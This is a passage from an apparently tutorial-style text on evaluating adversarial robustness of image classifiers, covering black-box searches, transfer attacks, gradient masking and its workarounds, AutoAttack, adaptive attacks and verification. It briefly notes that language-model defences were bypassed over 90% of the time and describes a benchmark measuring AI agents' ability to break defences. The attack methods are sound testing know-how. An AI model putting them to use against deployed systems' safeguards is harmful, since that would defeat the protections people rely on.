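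At (0.1, 0.1), the exact gradient sent the earlier search past the failure because it did not reflect the neuron that switches on just beyond that point. SPSA compares points 0.05 away on either side, so its estimate includes the neuron's effect. Uesato and colleagues point out that an exact gradient describes only an infinitesimally small region, while SPSA measures the effect of changes of a definite size.

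With thousands of inputs, each estimated slope also contains a random contribution from every other input. For a linear score with n inputs, averaging k estimates gives a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is about

√( k / (k + n) )

For the photograph, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is 0.04 with 256 estimates and 0.23 with 8,192, compared with about 0.003 for a single random direction. A step along the 8,192-estimate gradient therefore lowers the margin 23% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient, so the search can make progress even when its estimates of individual slopes are inaccurate.

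Natural evolution strategies, or NES, work in almost the same way but draw the entries of v from a bell curve. Uesato and colleagues compared both methods with ZOO, which estimates slopes one input at a time. They attacked an ImageNet network with 75% accuracy on 100 random images, with a maximum-norm budget of 2 brightness levels and up to 300 steps:

| Estimates per step | Accuracy left by SPSA | Accuracy left by NES | Accuracy left by ZOO |
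|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

At two queries per estimate, SPSA could use up to about 154,000 queries per image in the first row and 4.9 million in the last, although most searches succeeded much sooner. ZOO might have done better with two shortcuts that its designers used on ImageNet but this comparison omitted. Searches on the smaller CIFAR-10 images took far fewer queries. SPSA reduced a network's accuracy from 94.5% to below 5% with 2,048 queries per image, and all three methods reduced it to 0% with fewer than 32,768.

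### Random search with squares

A searcher can also work without slopes by making a random change and keeping it only if the margin falls. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, made this efficient by changing one square patch of the image at a time. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* describes the attack as minimising the margin between class scores, so the searcher needs to see as much of the model's output as for SPSA.

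According to *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022), the search shrinks the side length of the square over time on a schedule, and it always uses the whole perturbation budget. With a maximum-norm budget, the pixels in the square therefore move to the edge of their allowed range.

Changing pixels in square blocks can take fewer queries than changing them one at a time. Suppose a model computes a linear score on a 28 × 28 digit, and the search first raises every pixel by ε, then lowers them one at a time and keeps each change that reduces the margin. If we ignore the limits on brightness, the search finds the exact worst case after 784 trials. If all the weights within each 7 × 7 block have the same sign, it can lower whole blocks and needs only 16 trials. Neighbouring pixels often affect an image network in similar ways, because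 its filters process small patches. Where the signs vary within a block, the search needs smaller squares, which is a reason to shrink them over time.

The attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best previous attack with a maximum-norm budget. They tested it on several ImageNet networks and counted any wrong answer as a success.

### When the model returns only a label

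When a model returns only a label, SPSA and the Square Attack have nothing to guide them, because small changes to the input rarely alter the label. Label-only searches instead start with an input that the model already labels differently from the original, such as random noise or a photograph of something else, and move it closer to the original while keeping the labels different.

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in 2017, does this by trial and error. It takes a random step that stays roughly the same distance from the original, then a small step towards the original. If the label is still wrong, it keeps the new point. Otherwise it tries again. It adjusts its step sizes according to how often it succeeds.

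HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2019, uses labels to estimate a gradient. It first finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the line between the misclassified input and the original. Ten queries narrow the position down to about a thousandth of the line. It then makes k small random changes uᵢ around that point and computes

direction = (1/k) · Σᵢ sᵢ · uᵢ

where sᵢ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The average points away from the correctly classified side. The search takes a step in that direction and then halves the line to the original again, usually ending closer to it.

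In the two-input model, a search could begin at (0.5, 0), which is misclassified but outside the budget of 0.3. The line from there to the original input, (0, 0), crosses the boundary at (0.35, 0). At that point, raising either input by 0.05 gives a wrong label and lowering either gives a right one, so the estimated direction is to raise both equally. A step of 0.1 in each input leads to (0.45, 0.1). The line from there to the original input crosses the boundary at about (0.286, 0.064), which is within the budget. The search has then found a failure after about 25 queries, twice as many as SPSA.

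In high dimensions, most random changes barely alter the margin. The starting point therefore has to be extremely close to the boundary, or every change will produce the same label and the average will carry no information. A label-only search starts with a misclassified input, so its success rate means little without a distance limit. Testers should report for how many images the search found a misclassified input within that limit after a stated number of queries.

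### Failures found on another model

A tester who owns a similar model can search it with gradients and try the resulting inputs on the target, at a cost of one query each. Szegedy and colleagues tested this in 2013 with six MNIST models. They found a small change to each training image that made one model fail, then showed the changed images to the other five. Three of the models were linear and differed only in how strongly a penalty kept their weights small. The table gives the percentage of images that each target misclassified:

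| Images changed to fool | Linear, weak penalty | Linear, medium penalty | Linear, strong penalty | Two layers of 100 | Two layers of 200 | Auto-encoder | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium penalty | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| Linear, strong penalty | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
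| Two layers of 100 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.058 |
| Two layers of 200 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |
| Nothing (unchanged images) | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |

Between different models, the rates range from 2% to 87.1% and depend on which of the two models the images were made for. Images that fooled the linear model with a medium penalty also fooled the one with a weak penalty 87.1% of the time, but only 11.7% transferred the other way. Part of this difference arises because the models with stronger penalties took larger changes to fool. The rates also include errors the models make on unchanged images. The linear model with a strong penalty misclassified 21.1% of the images made for the smaller two-layer network and 21.2% of the unchanged images.

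Altered inputs transferred more often between models with similar training data, and larger changes also transferred more often. When Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the data, each network misclassified only 5% to 8% of the test images altered to fool a network trained on the other half, compared with about 2% of unchanged images. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rates rose to between 22% and 50%, while the error rate for random noise of that size stayed below 3%. The smallest change that fools one model moves the input just past that model's decision boundary, and another model's boundary may lie slightly further out. A tester who wants inputs that transfer should therefore use the largest change allowed instead of stopping at the first failure.

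A tester without a similar model can train one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, started with a small set of images, had the target label them, and trained a substitute on those labels. They then used the substitute's gradient to alter each image in the direction that most affected its score for the target's label. They added the altered images to the set, had the target label them, and trained the substitute again. This trains the substitute to imitate the target where the target's answers are changing, and it requires only labels from the target. If each round doubles the set, 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The tester makes those 6,400 queries only once, because the finished substitute can be used to produce failures for any number of images.

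### Why a failure to transfer proves little

Transferred images can show that the target fails, but if they do not fool it, they say little about its robustness. A longer search on the substitute does not solve this problem, because it finds ever better failures of the wrong model. Uesato and colleagues note that even a completely fragile target can keep anything from none to all of its normal accuracy on transferred images, depending on how similar the two models are. Besides the image-cleaning denoiser, three other defences that they tested looked better on images from a substitute than under a direct search:

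| Defence | Dataset and budget | Accuracy on transferred images | Accuracy after a direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing each image as a JPEG | ImageNet, 2 levels | 15% | 0%, with SPSA |
| Resizing and padding each image at random | ImageNet, 2 levels | 36% | About 1%, with gradients averaged over the random choices |
| Moving each image towards more typical ones (PixelDefend) | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 75% | 10%, with SPSA |

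For random resizing, the substitute was an average of 21 fixed versions of the defended system, so it was much more similar to the target than an outsider's model would usually be. The transferred images still missed at least a third of the failures that the direct search found. SPSA helped with the other two defences because JPEG compression has no useful gradient and PixelDefend's gradient shrinks to almost nothing as it passes back through the cleaning procedure.

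### Measured differences between white-box and black-box searches

Recent experiments that ran both kinds of search on the same models show how much internal access is worth. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, attacked adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with a maximum-norm budget of 8 levels. They ran 100 steps of PGD on each network, and separately transferred images from a smaller, normally trained network. These are their results for three versions of one architecture, which differ in the changes they were trained to resist and in the rule for updating the weights (SGD or Muon):

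| Training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy on transferred images | Accuracy under white-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against maximum-norm changes, with SGD | 80.02% | 76.38% | 46.53% |
| Against maximum-norm changes, with Muon | 83.16% | 79.83% | 49.41% |
| Against Euclidean changes, with Muon | 89.97% | 86.86% | 28.77% |

For the first network, transfer lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while the white-box search lowered it by 33.5. The transfer test also ranked the networks incorrectly. The third network looked best on transferred images, mostly because it was best on unchanged ones, but it was by far the weakest under PGD. An adversarially trained substitute might have produced images that transfer better, so the gap may partly reflect the choice of substitute.

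Query-based searches can also be much less effective than white-box searches. In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) tested an adversarially trained detector of unusual events in surveillance videos, with a budget of half a brightness level. They measured how often the detector scores an abnormal frame higher than a normal one. On a collection of traffic videos, this rate fell from 85.1% to 77.2% under 1,000 steps of white-box PGD, but only to 84.2% under NES and 83.5% under Bandit, another method that estimates gradients from queries. Across three datasets, the two black-box searches caused between 11% and 60% of the drop that PGD caused. *FrameShield* gives no query counts for this comparison, so longer searches might have narrowed the gap.

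An older result suggests that they can. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Uesato and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under a gradient search and 51% under SPSA, with a budget of 8 levels. SPSA could use up to 100 steps of 8,192 estimates, or about 1.6 million queries per image. Only 0.2% of images were misclassified under SPSA but not under the gradient search. On this network, internal access greatly reduced the number of queries but revealed only slightly more failures.

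Andriushchenko and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Square Attack sometimes does better than gradient searches. It is part of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks whose other three use gradients. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran all four separately on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and the Square Attack found the fewest failures. They consider this normal, and regard the Square Attack finding more failures than the gradient attacks as a warning that the gradients may be unreliable.

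### Choosing a method for the available access

| Output | Queries available per image | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Class scores | Tens of thousands or more | SPSA or NES, followed by the Square Attack |
| Class scores | Hundreds to a few thousand | Square Attack |
| Label only | Thousands or more | HopSkipJump, or the simpler Boundary Attack |
| Scores or label | A handful | Transfer from several models, using the whole budget |
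| Label only | A handful, but several thousand in total | Transfer from a substitute trained on the target's answers |

These ranges are rough, since large images and robust models need more queries.

Suppose the post office buys its digit reader from a supplier who offers only a query service. Searching for scanner faults with 1,000 queries for each of 10,000 digits would take 10 million queries, or about 28 hours at a hundredth of a second each. If the supplier allows only 100,000 queries, the office could run the same search on 100 randomly chosen digits. The measured accuracy would then have a sampling error of up to 10 percentage points either way, but spending ten queries on each of the 10,000 digits would be worse, because the search would find almost nothing. For crooked envelopes, the office doesn't need access to the model's internals. It can submit all 525 rotated and shifted versions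 of a digit and read the labels to determine exactly whether the model misreads any of them.

The methods also work well together. A tester can try transferred images first, remove the digits that the target misclassifies, and use the remaining queries on the rest. A transferred image that the target still classifies correctly may have a lower margin than the original, which would make it a better starting point.

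## Judging a search that found nothing

When a search finds no failure, either the model is robust or the search was too weak to find the failures that exist. The reported robust accuracy looks the same in both cases, so testers also need evidence of how strong the search was.

### Robust or obscure

Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the true adversarial risk and the result of a particular search the model's obscurity to that search:

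obscurity = adversarial risk − loss found by the search

Obscurity is never negative, because no search can find a loss above the true worst case. Computing it exactly would require knowing the true risk, but any stronger search gives a lower bound on it. For example, PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy on transferred images but less than 10% under SPSA, so its obscurity to the transfer test was at least 65 percentage points of accuracy. The true figure may be higher, because each run of PixelDefend is slow and a longer SPSA search might have found more failures.

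A tester can often predict, before running a search, that it would miss failures even if they existed. Suppose a developer changes a classifier so that it returns only its top label. A gradient search then finds nothing because it has no gradient to follow, but the classifier still gets every input wrong that it got wrong before.

Uesato and colleagues examined a detector that used a network to estimate how typical an image is, and flagged images that scored as too unusual. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of normal CIFAR-10 images, it caught 99.7% of adversarial examples. But the search that produced those examples had not taken the detector into account. When they searched for images that were both misclassified and scored as typical, the detector caught none of them. This second search was an adaptive attack, which is a search designed for the particular model and defence under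 test.

### Three causes of gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studies defences whose design masks the gradient, so that a search cannot follow it to failures that still exist. The paper traces this masking to three causes and gives a way around each.

Some defences include a step without a usable slope, such as rounding. Suppose the two-input model from the earlier sections, with margin 0.35 − x₁ − x₂ + 4 · max(0, x₂ − 0.1), first rounds each input to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to an input then usually has no effect, so both slopes are zero and the search never leaves (0, 0). To fix this, the search can keep the rounding when running the model but ignore it when computing the slopes. The slopes at (0, 0) are then −1 and −1, and steps of 0.1 lead through (0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2) to the failure at (0.3, 0.1), as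 they did without rounding.

Athalye and colleagues call this method "backward pass differentiable approximation". If a step barely changes its input, as with JPEG compression, the backward pass can skip it. For other steps, the searcher substitutes a smooth function with similar outputs. The slopes are then slightly wrong, so the search often needs more iterations. The search worked much less well, or not at all, when it also used the smooth function in the forward pass.

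Athalye and colleagues used this method against thermometer encoding, which replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-step scale, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding's designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by up to about 8 brightness levels. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 30%, less than the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The designers had trained the network against a weak search, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

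Other defences make random choices while they run, and a single gradient reflects only one set of choices. Averaging several gradients reduces this error. Suppose the true slope for a pixel is −1 and the randomness adds a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 5. One gradient has the right sign 58% of the time, an average of 25 gradients 84% of the time, and an average of 100 gradients 98% of the time. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off neurons, and its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step and reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0%. Averaging also defeated random resizing, whose designers had dismissed a search over many of its random choices as "computationally impossible".

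A defence can also process the image in a long loop. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive steps, so 100 steps with a slope of 0.9 shrink the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, while 100 steps with a slope of 1.1 make it almost 14,000 times larger. One remedy is to search over a different variable. If the loop g leaves certain images unchanged and a smooth function h produces such images from a list of numbers z, then

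g(h(z)) = h(z)

and the search can vary z without computing slopes through the loop.

Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found misclassified images among the generator's outputs. A perfect version of the defence would leave these images unchanged, so the classifier would still misclassify them. The real version finds the closest image only approximately, which interfered with this attack. A second attack, which approximated the gradients of the search for the closest image, succeeded 45% of the time.

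Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), using each defence's own dataset and kind of budget:

| Defence | Cause of masking | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Step without a usable slope | 0% |
| Image transformations, such as JPEG compression | Steps without a usable slope, some of them random | 0% |
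| Detector based on distances to neighbouring inputs | Step without a usable slope | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Long loop | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Long loop | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues studied the nine defenses at the conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, so they did not hand-pick easy targets. Seven of the nine relied on masking. They count six of these as completely broken and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly broken. They could not disprove the claims for the other two, both versions of adversarial training.

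### Five checks for a masked gradient

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs. A tester can look for them with standard tools, before designing an attack for the particular defence:

| Check | Normal result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a single gradient step with a search of many steps | The longer search finds more failures | The single step finds more |
| Compare the gradient search with a black-box search | The gradient search finds at least as many failures | The black-box search finds more |
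| Remove the limit on the size of the change | Every image fails | Some images survive |
| Try 100,000 or more random points around images that survived | No failures | Random sampling finds failures |
| Raise the budget in stages | The number of failures rises clearly | The number of failures hardly changes |

The check with unlimited changes works because the search can replace the image with one from another class. The post office can run a similar check on its digit reader with a budget of 0.5, which lets the search turn every image into the same grey one. True robust accuracy is then at most 10% if the ten digits are equally common, so a search that leaves accuracy at 60% has missed failures on at least half of the images.

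Random sampling can expose a search that has stalled for other reasons. In the two-input model without rounding, a search with steps of 0.3 gets stuck in a cycle and never finds a failure, but about 1 in 216 random points is a failure. In a model with thousands of inputs, random sampling detects only much larger faults. It is also slow, since 100,000 runs at a hundredth of a second each take about 17 minutes per image.

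A black-box search clearly did better than gradient searches against k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. A slight change to the image can therefore abruptly change which neurons are active. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the defence's designers intended it to mask the gradient. They reported 52.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. When Croce and Hein tested it, one gradient search found no failures, and two others reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%. The Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%.

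Smaller differences are harder to interpret. Croce and Hein also tested nine MNIST networks, and on eight of them the Square Attack found more failures than any of the gradient searches, by 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points. The gradient searches had missed some failures on these networks, but most of the measured robustness remained.

A model can also pass all five checks and still have a masked gradient. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might be incomplete, but many later papers treated a pass as proof that a defence did not rely on masking, according to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022). The paper's counterexample is parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns during training how much to add. Its designers had reported that it passed all five checks.

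Popovic and colleagues trained networks on 100 classes of ImageNet, with and without the noise, using adversarial training for both. They then ran ten steps of PGD from five starting points, first with ordinary gradients and then with averages of 25. These are the accuracies for the version with noise in the weights and one noise level per layer:

| Budget | Without noise | With noise, ordinary gradients | With noise, averaged gradients |
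|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4 levels | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

The noise made the networks less robust, although it appeared to make them more so. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checks but warn that even this may not reveal every case. Averaging would make no difference for the network without noise, because its gradient at a given point is always the same.

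### Planting failures for the search to find

All of these checks look for signs of a problem. A more direct way to test a search is to give it failures that certainly exist and see whether it finds them. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this by changing only the last layer of the network:

1. Take a test image and create random variations of it. Most should lie well inside the allowed set, and at least one should lie on its edge.
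2. Run all of them through the network, up to but not including the last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the original and the inner images and the other for those on the edge. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this test image.
4. Run the original search on the modified network, starting from the test image, and record whether it finds an allowed image that the network puts in the second class.
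5. Repeat this for many test images. The test score is the share of searches that succeed.

The edge images guarantee that a failure exists within the budget, so a good search should score close to 1. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. The earlier layers stay the same, so anything in them that masks the gradient is still there. The test rescales the new layer's weights to keep its outputs in the same range as before, because some searches stall when outputs are very large or very small.

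The test is too easy to be useful if the planted failures fill so much of the allowed set that even random guessing finds them. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore run a random search with about as many tries as the search under test and compare the two success rates. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the search almost always succeeds. The test gets harder with more inner images and easier with more edge images. A search fails the test if it never reaches near-certain success or does little better than random guessing.

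Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, all of which stronger attacks could break. Eleven evaluations failed, including one of a defence by Anindya Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had broken before. The search in that evaluation found the planted failures for only 4% of the images. The program had left the network's normalisation layers in training mode, so the model's behaviour changed during the search. After fixing this and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75, Zimmermann and colleagues got a perfect score on the test. The improved search also reduced the defence's accuracy from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

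Defences with a detector need two versions of the test. The search must find a planted failure that the detector misses in one version, and one that the detector catches in the other. A search that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. For one such defence, the original search scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. A new search that also made the image's activations resemble those of an image the detector accepts scored 0.99, and accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

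The test missed two of the 13 weak evaluations. In one, the search pushed images away from the network's own answer instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the mistake on images that the network had already misclassified. The test could not reveal this error because the modified network always classifies the starting image correctly. In the other, Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test hard enough, and random guessing still found the planted failures more than 75% of the time.

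Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Failing it does not prove that a defence works badly, or even that the search is useless. For four of the defences, the improved searches greatly reduced accuracy but still failed the test. All 13 original evaluations were known to be weak, so the result of 11 out of 13 shows how often weak evaluations fail the test, but not how often good ones do.

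### AutoAttack

Many weak evaluations come from a poor choice of step size or objective. To remove these choices, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four searches with fixed settings:

| Search | What it does | Length per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Looks for any error, adapting its step size | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with the score ratio | Aims at each of up to nine wrong classes in turn | 100 steps per class |
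| FAB | Uses gradients to look for the smallest change that leads to each of these classes | 100 steps per class |
| Square Attack | Changes random squares, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four searches succeeds. This can catch more failures than the best single search, because searches with similar success rates often break different images. On one CIFAR-10 network with a reported accuracy of 66.9% under attack, the two best searches individually lowered accuracy to 29.73% and 29.10%, while all four together lowered it to 26.93%.

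Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models and got lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 for eight of those. For the remaining model, the developers had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their result. A version adapted to average over randomness also gave lower accuracy than reported in all nine tests of randomised models.

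No single search was reliable on every model. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left one network with 89.48% accuracy, although two other searches reduced it to 0%. It improved on the published result for only 21 of the 49 models, while Auto-PGD with the score ratio did so for 45. The score-ratio search was never more than 12 points worse than the best of the four. It is probably the best choice for a tester who can run only one search, except on MNIST, where the Square Attack usually did best.

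Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it finds every failure. On two of the defences that Zimmermann and colleagues examined, individual searches from AutoAttack greatly reduced accuracy but missed too many planted failures to pass their test, so a better search for those defences probably exists.

### Why standard tests are not enough

Almost no developers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017. Nearly all did by 2020, but this did not solve the problem. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examined 13 defences from three leading conferences and presented new attacks that substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13. The developers of 12 confirmed that the attacks worked, and the other team did not reply.

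The new attacks used known techniques and were consistently simpler than those the developers had tried. Many developers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without considering how their own defence differed. The researchers read each paper and its code, formed a hypothesis about why the original search had failed, and tested it with the simplest gradient search they could. They added complexity only if that search didn't work. Often only one or two parts of a complicated defence mattered, and attacking those was enough.

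A recurring fault was an objective that did not measure success. Even a perfect optimiser fails if the highest value of its objective is not a failure of the model. For example, suppose that a search against a classifier with a detector maximises

classification loss − suspicion score

Suppose a search scores each image by subtracting the detector's suspicion score from the classifier's loss. An image with a loss of 9 and a suspicion score of 4 gets 5, while one with a loss of 3 and a suspicion score of 1 gets 2. If the classifier gets both images wrong and the detector rejects any image with a suspicion score above 2, only the second image is a failure of the whole system. A search that returns only its highest-scoring image would return the first and report that it found nothing.

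Many developers had also claimed that their defence worked better with adversarial training, but many of these combinations, including the one with thermometer encoding, were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the search used in training rarely finds failures, the model does not learn to resist a stronger search.

The paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked against all 13 defences. Automated attacks such as AutoAttack can still be useful, and AutoAttack often shows that a reported accuracy is too high without any knowledge of the defence. But it cannot check the code for problems, such as a program that attacks the wrong label. A developer whose model survives AutoAttack still needs somebody to look for weaknesses specific to that model.

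The problem also affects language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

### AI agents as testers

An AI agent can read a paper and its code, so it could automate some of the work that AutoAttack leaves to people. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents can do this. Each agent receives a description of a defence and a working implementation, and has to write a program that produces adversarial images. The benchmark scores the agent automatically by running the defended model on those images.

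To find defences, they started with 612,495 research papers and narrowed them to 211 that described sufficiently different defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, even after several hours of work, usually because it depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. That left 51 implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

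The difference between the two groups was large. In the conference version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report these shares of defences broken:

| Agent | Exercise-style defences | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences as the other. An agent's performance on tidy code is therefore weak evidence of how well it will handle a research team's original files.

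The benchmark can also mismeasure an agent's ability. A model might have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, though giving an early agent the attack paper did not improve its results much. Other defences can be broken by a search without gradients, which doesn't require understanding the code. The implementations may also use poor settings, so a successful attack does not prove that the original defence is broken. If no agent breaks a defence, it may be robust, or the agents may have been too weak.

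The two Claude models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) reports that by March 2026, AI agents working without human help had designed search algorithms for language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

### What proof adds

No amount of searching can prove that a network has no failures in an allowed set with too many inputs to try. Verification can, by calculating a limit that holds for every allowed input. Together, a proof and a search give a range for the true robust accuracy:

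proved accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the search

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on an MNIST network that its designers had trained to make proofs easier. The designers had proved that at least 93.32% of the test images stay correctly classified under any maximum-norm change of up to 0.3. AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified, so the true figure lies between these two percentages, a range of 64 of the 10,000 test images. The originally reported search had left 96.38%, which was at least 2.42 percentage points above the true figure.

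When the allowed set of changes is small, like the post office's 525 rotations and shifts, trying them all without finding a failure proves that there is none in the set. Continuous changes can't all be tried, so an exact verifier splits the problem into cases by which neurons are on. Within each case, a network built from weighted sums and on-off neurons is linear, so its lowest margin is easy to find.

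The two-input model has one such neuron, which switches on when x₂ passes 0.1. With a budget of 0.2, the cases are:

neuron off: m = 0.35 − x₁ − x₂, lowest at (0.2, 0.1), where m = 0.05

neuron on: m = −0.05 − x₁ + 3x₂, lowest at (0.2, 0.1), where m = 0.05

The margin is positive in both cases, so no failure exists within this budget. With a budget of 0.3, the lowest margin is −0.05, at the failure the gradient search found. Checking every case becomes difficult because the number of cases can double with each neuron that might be on or off, so 300 such neurons could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Verifiers can rule out many of these together, but in the worst case the number left to check still grows exponentially.

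We can also judge a search by comparing its result with the true worst case, which is practical to compute exactly for small networks. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier work on such networks that found PGD came close to the true worst case.

A cheaper method calculates a bound on the margin without separating the cases. With a budget of 0.2, each input of the two-input model lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the neuron's term is at least 0. The margin is therefore at least

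0.35 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0 = −0.05

This does not prove that the model is safe, although the exact calculation showed that it is. The bound is too low because it assumes that x₂ = 0.2 while a neuron is off, which cannot happen. With a budget of 0.15, the bound is 0.05 and the proof succeeds. This simple method works for budgets below 0.175, while the true limit is 0.25. More elaborate bounds come closer to that limit but take longer to compute. Developers can also train a network so that its bounds are tight, as the designers of the MNIST network did.

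Another kind of bound uses the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. The margin of the two-input model changes fastest when the neuron is on, so L = √(1² + 3²) = 3.16 per unit of Euclidean distance. The margin starts at 0.35, so no change smaller than 0.35/3.16 = 0.11 can cause a failure. The nearest failure is actually about 0.27 away.

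Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, apply this idea to a network followed by a simple classifier. If the classifier tolerates changes of size ε in the network's output, and the network stretches distances near the image by a factor of at most L, the whole system tolerates changes of size ε/L to the image. Calculating L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so they instead encouraged a low L during training by checking randomly altered inputs. They acknowledge that the robustness is measured, not proved, because the random checks may have missed inputs where the network stretches distances more.

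Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network altogether. It adds bell-shaped noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and gives the most common answer. If the network gives the winning class with probability p, greater than one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change with a Euclidean norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, for example 1.28 for p = 0.9.

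Suppose we guess "dog" from a first batch of noisy copies, and the network then classifies all 1,000 copies in a second batch as dogs. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, p is at least 0.001^(1/1000) = 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.25, this gives R = 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 brightness values, a change of this size is a root-mean-square change of about 3 brightness levels.

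The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size, but it has a small chance of being wrong and takes a thousand or more runs per image. Its guarantee also covers only the majority vote over many noisy runs, so the original network, run once without noise, may still fail on a smaller change.

Proofs have generally covered smaller changes than adversarially trained networks appear to withstand. Croce and Hein (2020) judged provable methods less robust than adversarial training on datasets like CIFAR-10 when large changes are allowed, and Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) also judged them less robust. The ranking can reverse when the distance between images is measured differently. Khan and colleagues cite a classifier that compares images with typical examples of each class, using a distance designed to match human perception. Its proved accuracy on CIFAR-10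 was 40.5%, while an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack was 9.8%.

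## Finding rare failures in agents and estimating how often they occur

An agent is a program that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as the software that steers a car, balances a robot or plays a board game. At each step, a network called the policy turns the agent's observations into its next action. Agent failures are harder to search for than image classifier failures. The searcher picks a starting situation, lets the agent run for hundreds or thousands of steps, and often learns only whether it failed. Many simulators are ordinary software that cannot pass a gradient back through these steps. Black-box methods such as SPSA work without a gradient, but they need a score that changes when the input changes. If an agent fails once in 100,000 runs, nearly every trial returns "no failure", however close the agent came to failing.

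### Predicting failures from weaker versions of the agent

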